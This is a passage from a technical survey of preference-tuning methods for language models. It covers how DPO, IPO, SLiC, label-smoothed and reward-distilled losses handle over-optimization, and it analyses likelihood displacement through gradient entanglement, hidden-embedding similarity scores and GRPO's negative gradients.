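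All three methods showed over-optimization: the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. Under weak regularization, most runs did best after only a quarter of the epoch, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. The 1B models reached much higher KL divergences than the larger models and deteriorated almost immediately with all three losses, including IPO.

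At the same β, IPO generally kept models closer to their reference, measured by KL divergence, than DPO or SLiC did, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimization. These results partly follow from the different meaning of β in IPO. This paper's IPO loss, $(\beta h - 1)^2$, sets a finite target of $1/\beta$ for $h$, twice that of Azar and colleagues. The 6.9B runs may also not have moved far enough from the reference model for quality to fall.

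SLiC's loss also stops pushing the margin up at $\beta h = 1$, yet SLiC behaved much like DPO, so a finite stopping point alone does not explain why IPO drifted less. The most obvious remaining difference is that SLiC's loss is flat above that point. Updates from other pairs can carry a margin far beyond $1/\beta$ without increasing the loss, whereas IPO's loss pulls the margin back.

To describe the rise and fall, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from earlier work on reward models in RLHF. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, the win rate follows

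$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

For positive $b$, the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then declines. It fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as this curve, so the evidence supports a hump-shaped relationship but doesn't establish this particular formula or the cause of the decline.

The training statistics were poor indicators of where the peak lay. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the share of pairs with a positive margin had little relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but it came entirely from larger models doing better on both measures and disappeared within each model size. Fitting IPO's target more closely therefore does not indicate a better model. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate on the 2.8B model, but the decline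 remained and may have become worse.

Rafailov and colleagues repeated the DPO and SLiC runs with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and saw the same pattern. They did not repeat the IPO runs, so the study's evidence for IPO's advantage comes from one model family and one task.

### What a fixed target leaves uncontrolled

The IPO loss depends on the two responses only through the margin. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that this keeps the ratio of their probabilities near the reference model's ratio but does not keep either probability near its reference value. In the earlier worked example for DPO, the margin was 10 both when the preferred response gained probability and when it lost some. At β = 0.05, IPO's target margin is also 10, so the IPO loss is zero in both cases and does not prevent the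 preferred response from becoming less likely.

Azar and colleagues give an example of the same gap in their appendix. The reference model gives three responses equal probability, but the data compare only the first two. Every model with the right ratio between those two minimizes the loss, including one that puts nearly all its probability on the third. The proof that the loss has a single minimum excludes this case by requiring $\mu$ to cover every response the reference model could write, which no preference dataset does.

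A fixed margin can also be too small to put a pair in the right order. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference model's log-probability for the dispreferred response exceeds that for the preferred one by more than $1/(2\beta)$, a model with zero IPO loss still assigns the dispreferred response a higher probability. At β = 0.1, this affects every pair with a gap above 5. Correcting a gap of 20 would require a β below 0.025, which raises the target margin for all the other pairs too.

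*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* points out that IPO can shrink the margin between two responses when the data include more evidence for the better one. Suppose $y_3$ is preferred to $y_2$, and $y_2$ to $y_1$. At β = 0.1, IPO can give each pair its target margin of 5, so the margin between $y_3$ and $y_1$ is 10. If we add a direct comparison in which $y_3$ beats $y_1$, its target is also 5. IPO cannot meet all three targets, and the best fit reduces the margin between $y_3$ and $y_1$ to 6.7. In a chain of ten responses, adding all the missing comparisons cuts the margin between best and worst from 45 to 9.

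The smaller margin is the correct one under the identity objective when $\mu$ is uniform. The larger margin arises because the derivation assumes independently drawn pairs, and a chain of neighbors does not meet that assumption. The flaw still matters to trainers, since the final model depends heavily on which comparisons someone happened to collect.

The objection with the most direct bearing on practice is that all pairs get the same target. A gap of 1/2 in implicit reward corresponds to a 62% preference under the Bradley-Terry model. For near-ties this exaggerates the difference, and for pairs where one answer is clearly better it understates it. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, argues that this uniform treatment makes IPO too cautious on informative pairs. His alternative first trains a reward model and uses its gap $m$ between the preferred and dispreferred response to weight the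 DPO loss:

$$-w(m) \log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad w(m) = \frac{\sigma(c\,m)}{\sigma(m)}$$

The coefficient $c$ is above 1 when the reward gap is small and below 1 when it is large. If raters' choices follow the reward model, the average loss over both possible labels is lowest at $\beta h = c\,m$. A near-tie therefore gets a larger margin than its reward gap implies, and an easy pair is meant to get a smaller one.

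Two details weaken the second half of that plan. On a pair with only one label, the weight only rescales the DPO loss, which still has no minimum at any finite margin. Rho also sets the weight to 1 when the reward model strongly disagrees with a label, because the formula would otherwise produce very large gradients. With that cap, an easy pair with a reward gap of 8 and a coefficient of 0.5 has an average target of 7.98 instead of the intended 4.

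Rho tested Margin Adaptive DPO on the same Reddit summarization task with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a language model judged summaries of 1,000 held-out posts. Across sampling temperatures, Margin Adaptive DPO led IPO by 65 to 68 points and plain DPO by 31 to 35 in net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. It led β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch of pairs, by only 2 to 11 points.

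In the ablation, a version that only amplified close pairs had a net win rate of 80–83% against the untuned model, compared with 42–45% for plain DPO and 48–52% for a version that only dampened easy pairs. DPO's lower win rate on this task thus seems to come mostly from learning too little from close pairs, and only slightly from overconfidence on easy pairs, the problem that IPO addresses. The result comes from one author testing his own method, which has several more settings to tune than IPO, so the size of its lead over IPO needs independent confirmation.

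### Label smoothing

Label smoothing creates a finite target while keeping DPO's logarithmic loss. Conservative DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit to Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, treats each label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon) \log \sigma(\beta h) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-\beta h)$$

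This is the loss that DPO would have if a fraction ε of raters had disagreed about every pair. Its minimum is at $\sigma(\beta h) = 1 - \varepsilon$, or

$$h = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

At β = 0.1, the target margin is 22 for ε = 0.1 and 46 for ε = 0.01. IPO's target at the same β is much smaller, at 5, which would correspond to an ε of 0.38.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that smoothing biases the loss. If labels really do flip at random, training on the smoothed version no longer estimates the loss on clean labels. They propose robust DPO, which subtracts the second term where conservative DPO adds it:

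$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon) \log \sigma(\beta h) + \varepsilon \log \sigma(-\beta h)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random label flips at rate ε, the robust DPO loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. For a single pair, DPO's gradient has weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$, which shrinks as the gap $h$ grows. Conservative DPO subtracts ε from this weight, so it reaches zero and then turns negative. Robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the weight stays positive and training keeps widening the gap. The table gives each method's weight at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, relative to its weight at the start of training. A negative number means that training narrows the gap.

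| Margin | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 22 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.36 | −3.4 |
| 50 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.21 | −9 |

On a pair with one label, robust DPO diverges more readily than DPO, and its loss falls without limit as the margin grows. It protects against wrong labels by combining many pairs through shared parameters, so that the errors cancel on average. Correcting for wrong labels can conflict with bounding the margin. If raters always prefer one response, but 10% of a pair's many recorded labels are flipped, DPO's best fit is a 90% preference and conservative DPO's is 82%. Robust DPO recovers the true 100%, which again requires an infinite margin.

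Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for models whose logits are linear in a fixed set of $d$ features, robust DPO's estimation error after $n$ comparisons with label flip rate $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$. Label noise multiplies the bound by 1.25 at a 10% flip rate and by 5 at 40%. They assume the trainer knows the flip rate, but in practice they tune it on held-out data. In their experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DPO did much worse at high noise levels, and robust DPO held up better than DPO and conservative DPO.

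A later comparison in *CompassDPO* (2026) is less favorable. It flipped 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in a dataset of 30,000 safety preferences. Conservative and robust DPO declined more slowly than plain DPO, but their results still dropped noticeably at the higher flip rates. Another robust variant, Dr. DPO, did better, and the paper's own method did best. Each paper reports the best results for its own method. Random flips also test robustness to wrong labels, not whether a model drifts too far when the labels are right.

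### Margins taken from a reward model

Reward model distillation gives each pair its own finite target. A trainer fits a reward model to the preference data, then trains the language model so that its implicit rewards match the reward model's scores. The loss for two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\, h(y_1, y_2)\big)^2$$

At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.3 gives a target margin of 3, and a gap of 2 gives a target of 20. Setting the reward to 1 for every winner and 0 for every loser gives IPO, apart from a rescaling of β. Once the reward model exists, the loss can also use pairs without preference labels. The reward model can be larger than the language model, and trainers can compute all its scores before training begins.

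*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proves that this loss leads to the same optimal model as RLHF if the reward is finite and the training pairs cover every prompt and response. The proof does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. The targets are only as moderate as the reward model's scores. A reward model fit to single labels without regularization produces ever larger score gaps, and distillation would copy them. But trainers can regularize the reward model or stop its training early, then check its scores before the language model learns from them.

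The paper also proposes a version for trainers who don't trust any single reward model. This version trains several reward models and, for each batch of pairs, uses the one whose scores are closest to the language model's current implicit rewards. An added KL term penalizes taking probability away from responses the reference model often gives.

Its main experiment tests what happens when preference data contain a misleading pattern. The researchers trained an "oracle" reward model on the Reddit summarization data, relabeled all pairs with it and later used it to score the results. They then built seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each. The share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across the sets, compared with 61% in the full relabeled data. All the language models and reward models started from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model. For both DPO and IPO, they tried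 seven regularization strengths and picked the best on validation data.

When longer summaries were preferred half the time or less, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and the version with several reward models generally did best. When longer summaries were preferred more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Adding the KL term to DPO without distillation brought no comparable benefit, so the distillation targets themselves seem to matter. IPO's finite margin gave no similar protection because IPO uses the same target for every pair, whether the label is informative or misleading.

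The several-model version succeeds partly because the researchers already knew which bias they needed to counter, and trained its five reward models on subsets with different shares of long preferred responses. The paper reports no gain from using several reward models when they were checkpoints from a single training run.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no artificial bias added, the differences nearly disappear. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, as judge, preferred DPO's responses to the SFT model's 64.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% for distillation from one reward model and 65.8% for distillation from several. In direct comparisons, distillation from several models beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%, with the rest ties, while distillation from one model and DPO each won 48.2%.

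## How can the preferred response become less likely while the loss falls?

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing the model before training, with parameters $\theta_{\text{init}}$, to the model after it, with parameters $\theta_{\text{fin}}$. Displacement has occurred on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ if the loss is lower at the end and the preferred responses' average log-probability has fallen:

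$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y_w \mid x)$$

The same inequality without the averages defines displacement for a single pair. Because this definition compares the end of training with the start, it excludes a response that gains probability early and later loses only part of the gain.

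Both responses in a pair can become less likely while the gap between them widens, because their probability can move to other responses. If only two responses were possible, widening the gap would always make the preferred one more likely. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

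### When the push down spills over

DPO's two pushes act on shared parameters, an interaction that Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call gradient entanglement. They derive when it makes the preferred response less likely. Let $a$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability with respect to the parameters, and $b$ the gradient of the dispreferred response's. A step of gradient descent on the DPO loss moves the parameters in the direction $a - b$. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change by

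$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\lVert a\rVert^2 - \langle a, b\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle a, b\rangle - \lVert b\rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. The inner product $\langle a, b\rangle$ measures the spillover between the two pushes, and it is large when both gradients are long and point in similar directions. The preferred response gains $\lVert a\rVert^2$ from its own push up and loses $\langle a, b\rangle$ from the push down on the other response. It becomes less likely when

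$$\langle a, b\rangle > \lVert a\rVert^2$$

The margin grows by $C\lVert a - b\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the loss on the pair falls either way. The table gives the changes, in units of $C$, for gradients of length 2 and 3 at different angles.

| Length of $a$ | Length of $b$ | Cosine of the angle | Preferred log-prob. | Dispreferred log-prob. | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | +4 | −9 | +13 |
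| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −4.2 | +3.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | +4.2 | +0.8 | +3.4 |

In the third row both responses become less likely, and in the last row both become more likely. The preferred response becomes less likely when the cosine exceeds $\lVert a\rVert / \lVert b\rVert$, which is two thirds here. A cosine can't exceed one, so a small step on a single pair makes the preferred response less likely only if the dispreferred response has the longer gradient.

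β enters only through $C$. Changing it makes the step larger or smaller but does not turn a fall into a rise at the same point in training. The same condition holds for IPO, whose loss also uses only the margin, as long as the margin is below its target.

Yuan and colleagues often found that the dispreferred response's gradient had the larger norm. A possible reason is that, under softmax, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits shrinks towards zero as the token's probability approaches one. SFT on the preferred responses makes their tokens likely and so shrinks their gradients, while DPO makes the dispreferred response's tokens less likely and so enlarges theirs. DPO training may therefore help create the conditions for displacement.

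In their runs on Reddit summarization, the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses in held-out pairs rose and fell together from step to step. Both trended upward in one run they show and downward in another, although the margin grew in each. With DPO, both usually fell. A rise in both would also be a problem if training were meant to make unsafe responses rare.

### Responses that differ in a few tokens

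Entanglement is easiest to follow in pairs with nearly identical text. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, observed that DPO lowers the preferred response's log-probability when only a few edits separate it from the dispreferred one. Yuan and colleagues adopt their assumptions and work out the change token by token, for two responses of equal length that differ in one word in the middle:

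- Before the differing word, the tokens and their contexts are identical, so the two pushes cancel.
- At the differing word, the preferred token gains probability and the dispreferred one loses it.
- After the differing word, the tokens are identical again but their contexts are not. Training raises each token in the preferred context and lowers the same token in the dispreferred context, and the second push can win.

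A small example shows why the shared ending loses probability. Suppose the next shared token has a probability of 0.8 after the preferred word and 0.6 after the dispreferred word, and only one other token is possible. Suppose also that a change to the logits in one context carries over fully to the other. The upward push on the shared token is proportional to one minus its probability in the preferred context, which is 0.2. The downward push is proportional to the same quantity in the dispreferred context, which is 0.4, so it is twice as strong. In units of the step size, the token's log-probability in the preferred response falls by 0.08. If the two differing words each started with a probability of 0.5, the preferred word's log-probability rises by 1 in the same units. A shared ending of thirteen or more such tokens loses more than that, so the whole preferred response becomes less likely.

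The result depends on each shared token being at least as likely after the preferred word as after the dispreferred one, an assumption Yuan and colleagues take from Pal and colleagues. This is plausible after SFT on the preferred responses. If the two probabilities were swapped, the shared token would gain 0.16 instead of losing 0.08.

To test the theory, Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred response gave the correct label, and the dispreferred response gave the opposite one. Only the words around the label differed between datasets.

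| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Preferred log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Positive. | Negative. | rose |
| Positive sentiment. | Negative sentiment. | fell |
| Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Negative sentiment based on my judgement. | fell further |

They also compared gradients token by token for a pair of responses with the same words before and after the label. The gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions, while those of the shared words were much more similar, with cosine similarities close to one for some. The words that express the preference therefore train as intended, and the spillover comes from the shared words.

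The experiment confirms the predicted order of the three datasets, but in the two where the preferred response's log-probability fell, the measured gradients did not satisfy the inequality that predicts a fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their approximation, which holds for very small steps, was too loose. The formula also describes a single pair, so it leaves out the effect of other pairs in the same batch on the log-probability.

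### How a single token can lose probability

Displacement can occur even when the responses are short and share no words. Razin and colleagues analyze a single prompt with two responses of one token each. A language model turns the prompt into a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $W_z$, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

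Their main simplification is to treat $h$ as a free parameter that training can move in any direction. In a real network, $h$ is the output of many layers whose weights also produce the hidden embeddings of every other text. With this simplification, and with very small steps, the preferred token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$\big\langle W_{y_w} - \bar{W},\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\big\rangle \;+\; \big(1 - \pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\lVert h\rVert^2, \qquad \bar{W} = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, W_z$$

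The left-hand term comes from moving the hidden embedding $h$, and the right-hand term comes from changing the output vectors. The right-hand term is never negative, so only moving $h$ can make the preferred token less likely.

Razin and colleagues' Theorem 1 multiplies out the left-hand term and identifies two quantities that push the preferred token down:

$$\langle W_{y_w}, W_{y_l}\rangle \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{z \neq y_w, y_l} \pi(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z,\, W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$$

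Two terms can make the preferred token $y_w$ less likely. The first is the similarity between its output vector, $W_{y_w}$, and that of the dispreferred token, $W_{y_l}$. The second is large when other tokens, especially likely ones, have output vectors that point in the direction of $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. By a companion theorem, the log-probability of each other token $z$ changes by $\langle W_z, W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$, plus an amount that is the same for all of them.

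This example uses invented numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, Yes, No and Never. The hidden embedding starts at (0, 0), so each token has a probability of 0.333, and training updates only that embedding. If No is preferred to Never, the update direction is No's unembedding vector minus Never's, or (−1, 1) − (−2, 1) = (1, 0). A step of length 1 moves the hidden embedding to (1, 0) and gives logits of −1 for No, −2 for Never and 2 for Yes.

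| Token | Output vector | Start | After a step for No over Never | After a step for No over Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | 0.333 | 0.047 | 0.265 |
| Never | (−2, 1) | 0.333 | 0.017 | 0.721 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | 0.333 | 0.936 | 0.013 |

The margin between No and Never has risen from 0 to 1, so the DPO loss at β = 0.1 has fallen from 0.693 to 0.644. Yet the model now answers Yes 94% of the time. No and Never both lie to the left of the origin, with Never further out, so subtracting Never from No gives a vector that points right, towards Yes. Moving in that direction lowers the probability of both No and Never, but lowers Never's by a larger factor.

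The last column shows a step of the same length for a pair with No preferred over Yes. The probability of No rises slightly at first and then drops to 0.265, so this is also displacement. The lost probability goes to Never, and the chance of a negative answer rises from 67% to 99%. In Razin and colleagues' terms, this displacement is benign and the one in the previous column is catastrophic.

Yuan and colleagues prove that a single preferred token always gains probability. This only appears to conflict with displacement, because they assume that the hidden embedding stays fixed and that training changes only the output vectors. Razin and colleagues prove the same result for that case. Their proof also limits an explanation by Ren and Sutherland (2024), who attributed displacement to a "squeezing effect" derived with a fixed hidden embedding.

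### Training on one prompt

Razin and colleagues tested the single-token case on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, such as "Doing bad things is sometimes necessary in order to accomplish important goals" (an example from their presentation of the work). The answer was a single token such as Yes, Sure, No or Never. After one epoch of SFT on 1,000 of these prompts, they ran 100 steps of DPO at β = 0.1 on one randomly chosen prompt. They did this ten times for each model and pair of tokens, using a different prompt each time. To exclude unstable training, they kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step. This left five to ten runs per setting for DPO after SFT.

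The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two training steps, averaged over the runs. It also includes results from repeating the runs without SFT and with IPO.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | DPO after SFT | DPO without SFT | IPO after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 | 0.88 → 0.01 |
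| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.62 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 | 0.99 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 | 0.91 → 0.66 |

With DPO after SFT, the preferred token's probability dropped by 0.21 to 0.96 during stretches of training in which the loss kept falling. Most of these drops are not displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares the end of training with its start. In four of the six settings, the preferred token's probability was still above its starting value after 100 steps, by 0.18 for OLMo with Yes over No and by 0.71 to 0.86 for the other three. The exceptions are OLMo with No over Never and Llama with Yes over No, where the probability ended close to zero.

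Even in those two settings, much of the lost probability went to other spellings of the same answer that a reader would barely tell apart. Language models have different tokens for the same word depending on whether it has a capital letter or a leading space. By the end of the Llama runs, the model had moved nearly all its probability from "Yes" to the lowercase "yes" and to versions with a leading space.

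When OLMo was trained to prefer No over Never, probability briefly moved to the opposite answer, which is the more worrying kind of shift. After five steps, the probability of Yes had risen by 0.40 on average, and Yes was among the three biggest gainers in all eight stable runs. A model stopped at that point would often have given the opposite of the preferred answer. The model had recovered by step 25, when "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90 and Yes was no longer among the biggest gainers. The early jump to Yes resembles the illustration above, where the hidden embedding moves away from both negative answers. The recovery does not occur in the illustration, which has no alternative spelling of No and never changes the output vectors.

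IPO also made the preferred response less likely, with falls ranging from 0.01 to 0.87. These were smaller than DPO's in five of the six settings. However, Razin and colleagues trained IPO with β = 0.01 and a tenth of DPO's learning rate, because higher rates made it unstable. The lower learning rate alone could account for much of the difference.

### From one token to whole responses

With longer responses, the spillover can happen in a second way. The model computes a separate hidden embedding before each token, from the prompt and the tokens so far. If all these embeddings are free parameters, changing one doesn't change the others, but every position still uses the same output vectors. An update at a position with hidden embedding $h'$ changes the output vectors in proportion to $h'$, which changes the logits at another position, with hidden embedding $h$, in proportion to $\langle h,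 h'\rangle$. Making a token of the dispreferred response less likely can therefore also make tokens of the preferred response less likely wherever the hidden embeddings are similar.

Razin and colleagues' Theorem 3 adds up these effects over all pairs of positions. Let $h^w_k$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h^l_k$ the same for the dispreferred response. On top of the single-token effect, the preferred response's log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

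$$\sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\langle h^w_k, h^l_{k'}\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\,\langle h^w_k, h^w_{k'}\rangle$$

The coefficients lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's prediction errors at the two positions. A coefficient is positive when the errors point the same way, for example when the correct token is the same at both positions and the model underestimates its probability. It is usually negative when the responses choose different tokens in the same context, which is why the differing words in Yuan and colleagues' sentiment labels did not lower each other's probability.

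Computing every coefficient would be laborious. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of them were positive on average across three models and two datasets, so they set them all to one. The double sums then collapse into inner products of two totals, and the result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^w_k,\; \sum_{k'} h^l_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_{k} h^w_k \Big\rVert^2$$

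A higher score predicts more displacement. The formula has the same shape as Yuan and colleagues' condition, $\langle a, b\rangle - \lVert a\rVert^2 > 0$, with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The score takes much less computation because it needs only one forward pass over the dataset and no gradients. If the embeddings of the preferred response sum to (2, 0) and those of the dispreferred response sum to (3, 0), the score is 6 − 4 = 2. If the dispreferred response's embeddings sum to (1, 2), the score is 2 − 4 = −2, and the theory predicts less displacement.

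Deriving the score from Theorem 3 means ignoring the signs of nearly a third of the coefficients. The theorem does not account for the layers that produce the hidden embeddings, although in a real network updating those layers changes the embeddings of both responses at once. It also describes only the direction of change at one moment, not the result of a long training run. Razin and colleagues acknowledge these limits and rely on experiments to show that the score is still useful.

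### Does the score find the harmful pairs?

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank preference pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm under each of the three models. They took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking: the lowest scores, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest scores. They trained the model with DPO on each subset for one epoch, which is only 16 updates at their batch size of 32, and measured the change in the preferred responses' average log-probability. On UltraFeedback, they repeated every run three times.

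The order of the five subsets matched the theory for every model. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell more in subsets with higher CHES scores, and it rose for the lowest-scoring pairs. The results on AlpacaFarm and with IPO were similar.

Two other measures of similarity did not predict displacement. One was length-adjusted edit distance, based on the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as an indicator. The other was the inner product between the final hidden embeddings of the two responses. When the researchers formed the subsets by either measure, the preferred responses became more likely in almost all of them, and the few decreases were small.

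The failure of edit distance here is consistent with the sentiment experiment. Yuan and colleagues compared pairs identical except for one word, and the shared ending made the preferred response less likely. Two ordinary chatbot answers to the same prompt seldom match word for word, so their edit distance indicates little about how training on one affects the other.

Response length offers a competing explanation for CHES's success. Almost all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models, over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. A longer dispreferred response therefore adds more positive terms to the score. In the extreme case where every hidden embedding is the same vector $v$, the score depends only on the two lengths:

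$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \lVert v\rVert^2\, |y_w|\,\big(|y_l| - |y_w|\big)$$

A preferred response of 100 tokens and a dispreferred one of 150 would score $5{,}000\,\lVert v\rVert^2$, and swapping the lengths would give $-7{,}500\,\lVert v\rVert^2$. Razin and colleagues noticed this pattern in their data. The dispreferred response was often longer than the preferred one in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring pairs. They compared the score with two other measures but not with the difference in length, so the experiment does not show how much of the prediction comes from length and how much from similarity.

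They also define a version that replaces the sums with averages over each response:

$$\overline{\text{CHES}}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \bar{h}^w, \bar{h}^l \Big\rangle - \big\lVert \bar{h}^w \big\rVert^2$$

This version is zero when the embeddings are identical, regardless of the lengths. Razin and colleagues successfully used it to filter the training data in an experiment on refusing unsafe prompts, which is some evidence that similarity matters apart from length.

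### What the earlier explanations got right

Researchers had already proposed several causes of displacement. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) pointed to limited model capacity and to training on many examples at once. Pal and colleagues stressed the overlap between multi-token responses. *From r to Q* linked displacement to the SFT stage before DPO, arguing that some decline is to be expected.

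The single-prompt runs show that none of these conditions is necessary. Llama-3-8B has far more capacity than it needs to learn one preference, yet its probability for the preferred response, Yes, fell from 0.99 to 0.03 after training on one pair. Each response was a single token, so the two shared no text. Without the SFT stage, Llama's probability for the preferred token fell by 0.84 and 0.99 on the two pairs of answers.

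These conditions can still make displacement worse. Razin and colleagues show how a second training pair can lower the preferred response of the first. For single-token responses, the effect of a pair with prompt $\tilde{x}$, preferred token $\tilde{y}_w$ and dispreferred token $\tilde{y}_l$ on the log-probability of $y_w$ given $x$ is proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{1}[y_w = \tilde{y}_w] - \mathbb{1}[y_w = \tilde{y}_l] + \pi(\tilde{y}_l \mid x) - \pi(\tilde{y}_w \mid x)\Big)\,\langle h_x, h_{\tilde{x}}\rangle$$

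Each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The inner product between the prompts' hidden embeddings was almost always positive in the models examined, so the bracket usually determines the sign. The bracket is negative when the labels conflict, meaning that one pair's preferred token is the other's rejected token.

Pairs that don't contradict each other can also interfere. Suppose Sure is the preferred response in the first pair, and Yes is preferred to No in the second, which has a different prompt. If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.5 and No 0.1 on the first prompt, the bracket is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Training on the second pair makes Yes more likely on both prompts, and part of the added probability on the first comes from Sure. Many such effects add up in a dataset with thousands of pairs, which fits Tajwar and colleagues' observation that more training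 examples make displacement worse.

### Reinforcement learning with negative examples

Reinforcement learning can produce the same effect when it penalizes bad answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method common in training models to reason, samples several answers to a prompt and scores them. It then raises the log-probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers that of the others. Leaving aside the clipping and length adjustments that practical versions add, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probability of answer $j$ by about

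$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x) \approx \eta \sum_{i} A_i\, \langle g_j, g_i\rangle$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability and $A_i$ is its score relative to the group, negative for a below-average answer. A correct answer loses probability if the incorrect ones have gradients that are similar enough to its own and long enough. Solutions to the same mathematical problem often share most of their steps, so large spillovers are likely.

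*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng et al., 2025) reports that the probability of correct answers rises little during GRPO training and sometimes falls. Unlike DPO on a fixed dataset, GRPO keeps sampling from the model as it changes. If the lost probability goes to a wrong answer, that answer becomes more likely to appear in a later sample, and training can then lower its probability.

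## Where does the lost probability go?

When both responses in a pair become less likely, the probability they lose can go to a better answer, a paraphrase of the preferred response, or gibberish. The DPO loss is the same in each case. Where the probability ends up depends on which models have a low loss and which of them gradient descent reaches when it starts from the reference model.

### Changes that leave every margin alone

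In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues use linear algebra to show how little a preference dataset determines. Let $v$ be a vector with one entry for every possible combination of prompt and response, containing the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Each preference pair becomes a row $q_i$ with +1 in the preferred response's position, −1 in the dispreferred response's and 0 everywhere else. The product $q_i^\top v$ is then the pair's margin, and the loss is

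$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i^\top v\big)$$

For DPO, $g(z) = -\log \sigma(z)$. IPO and SLiC use a different $g$ with the same rows.

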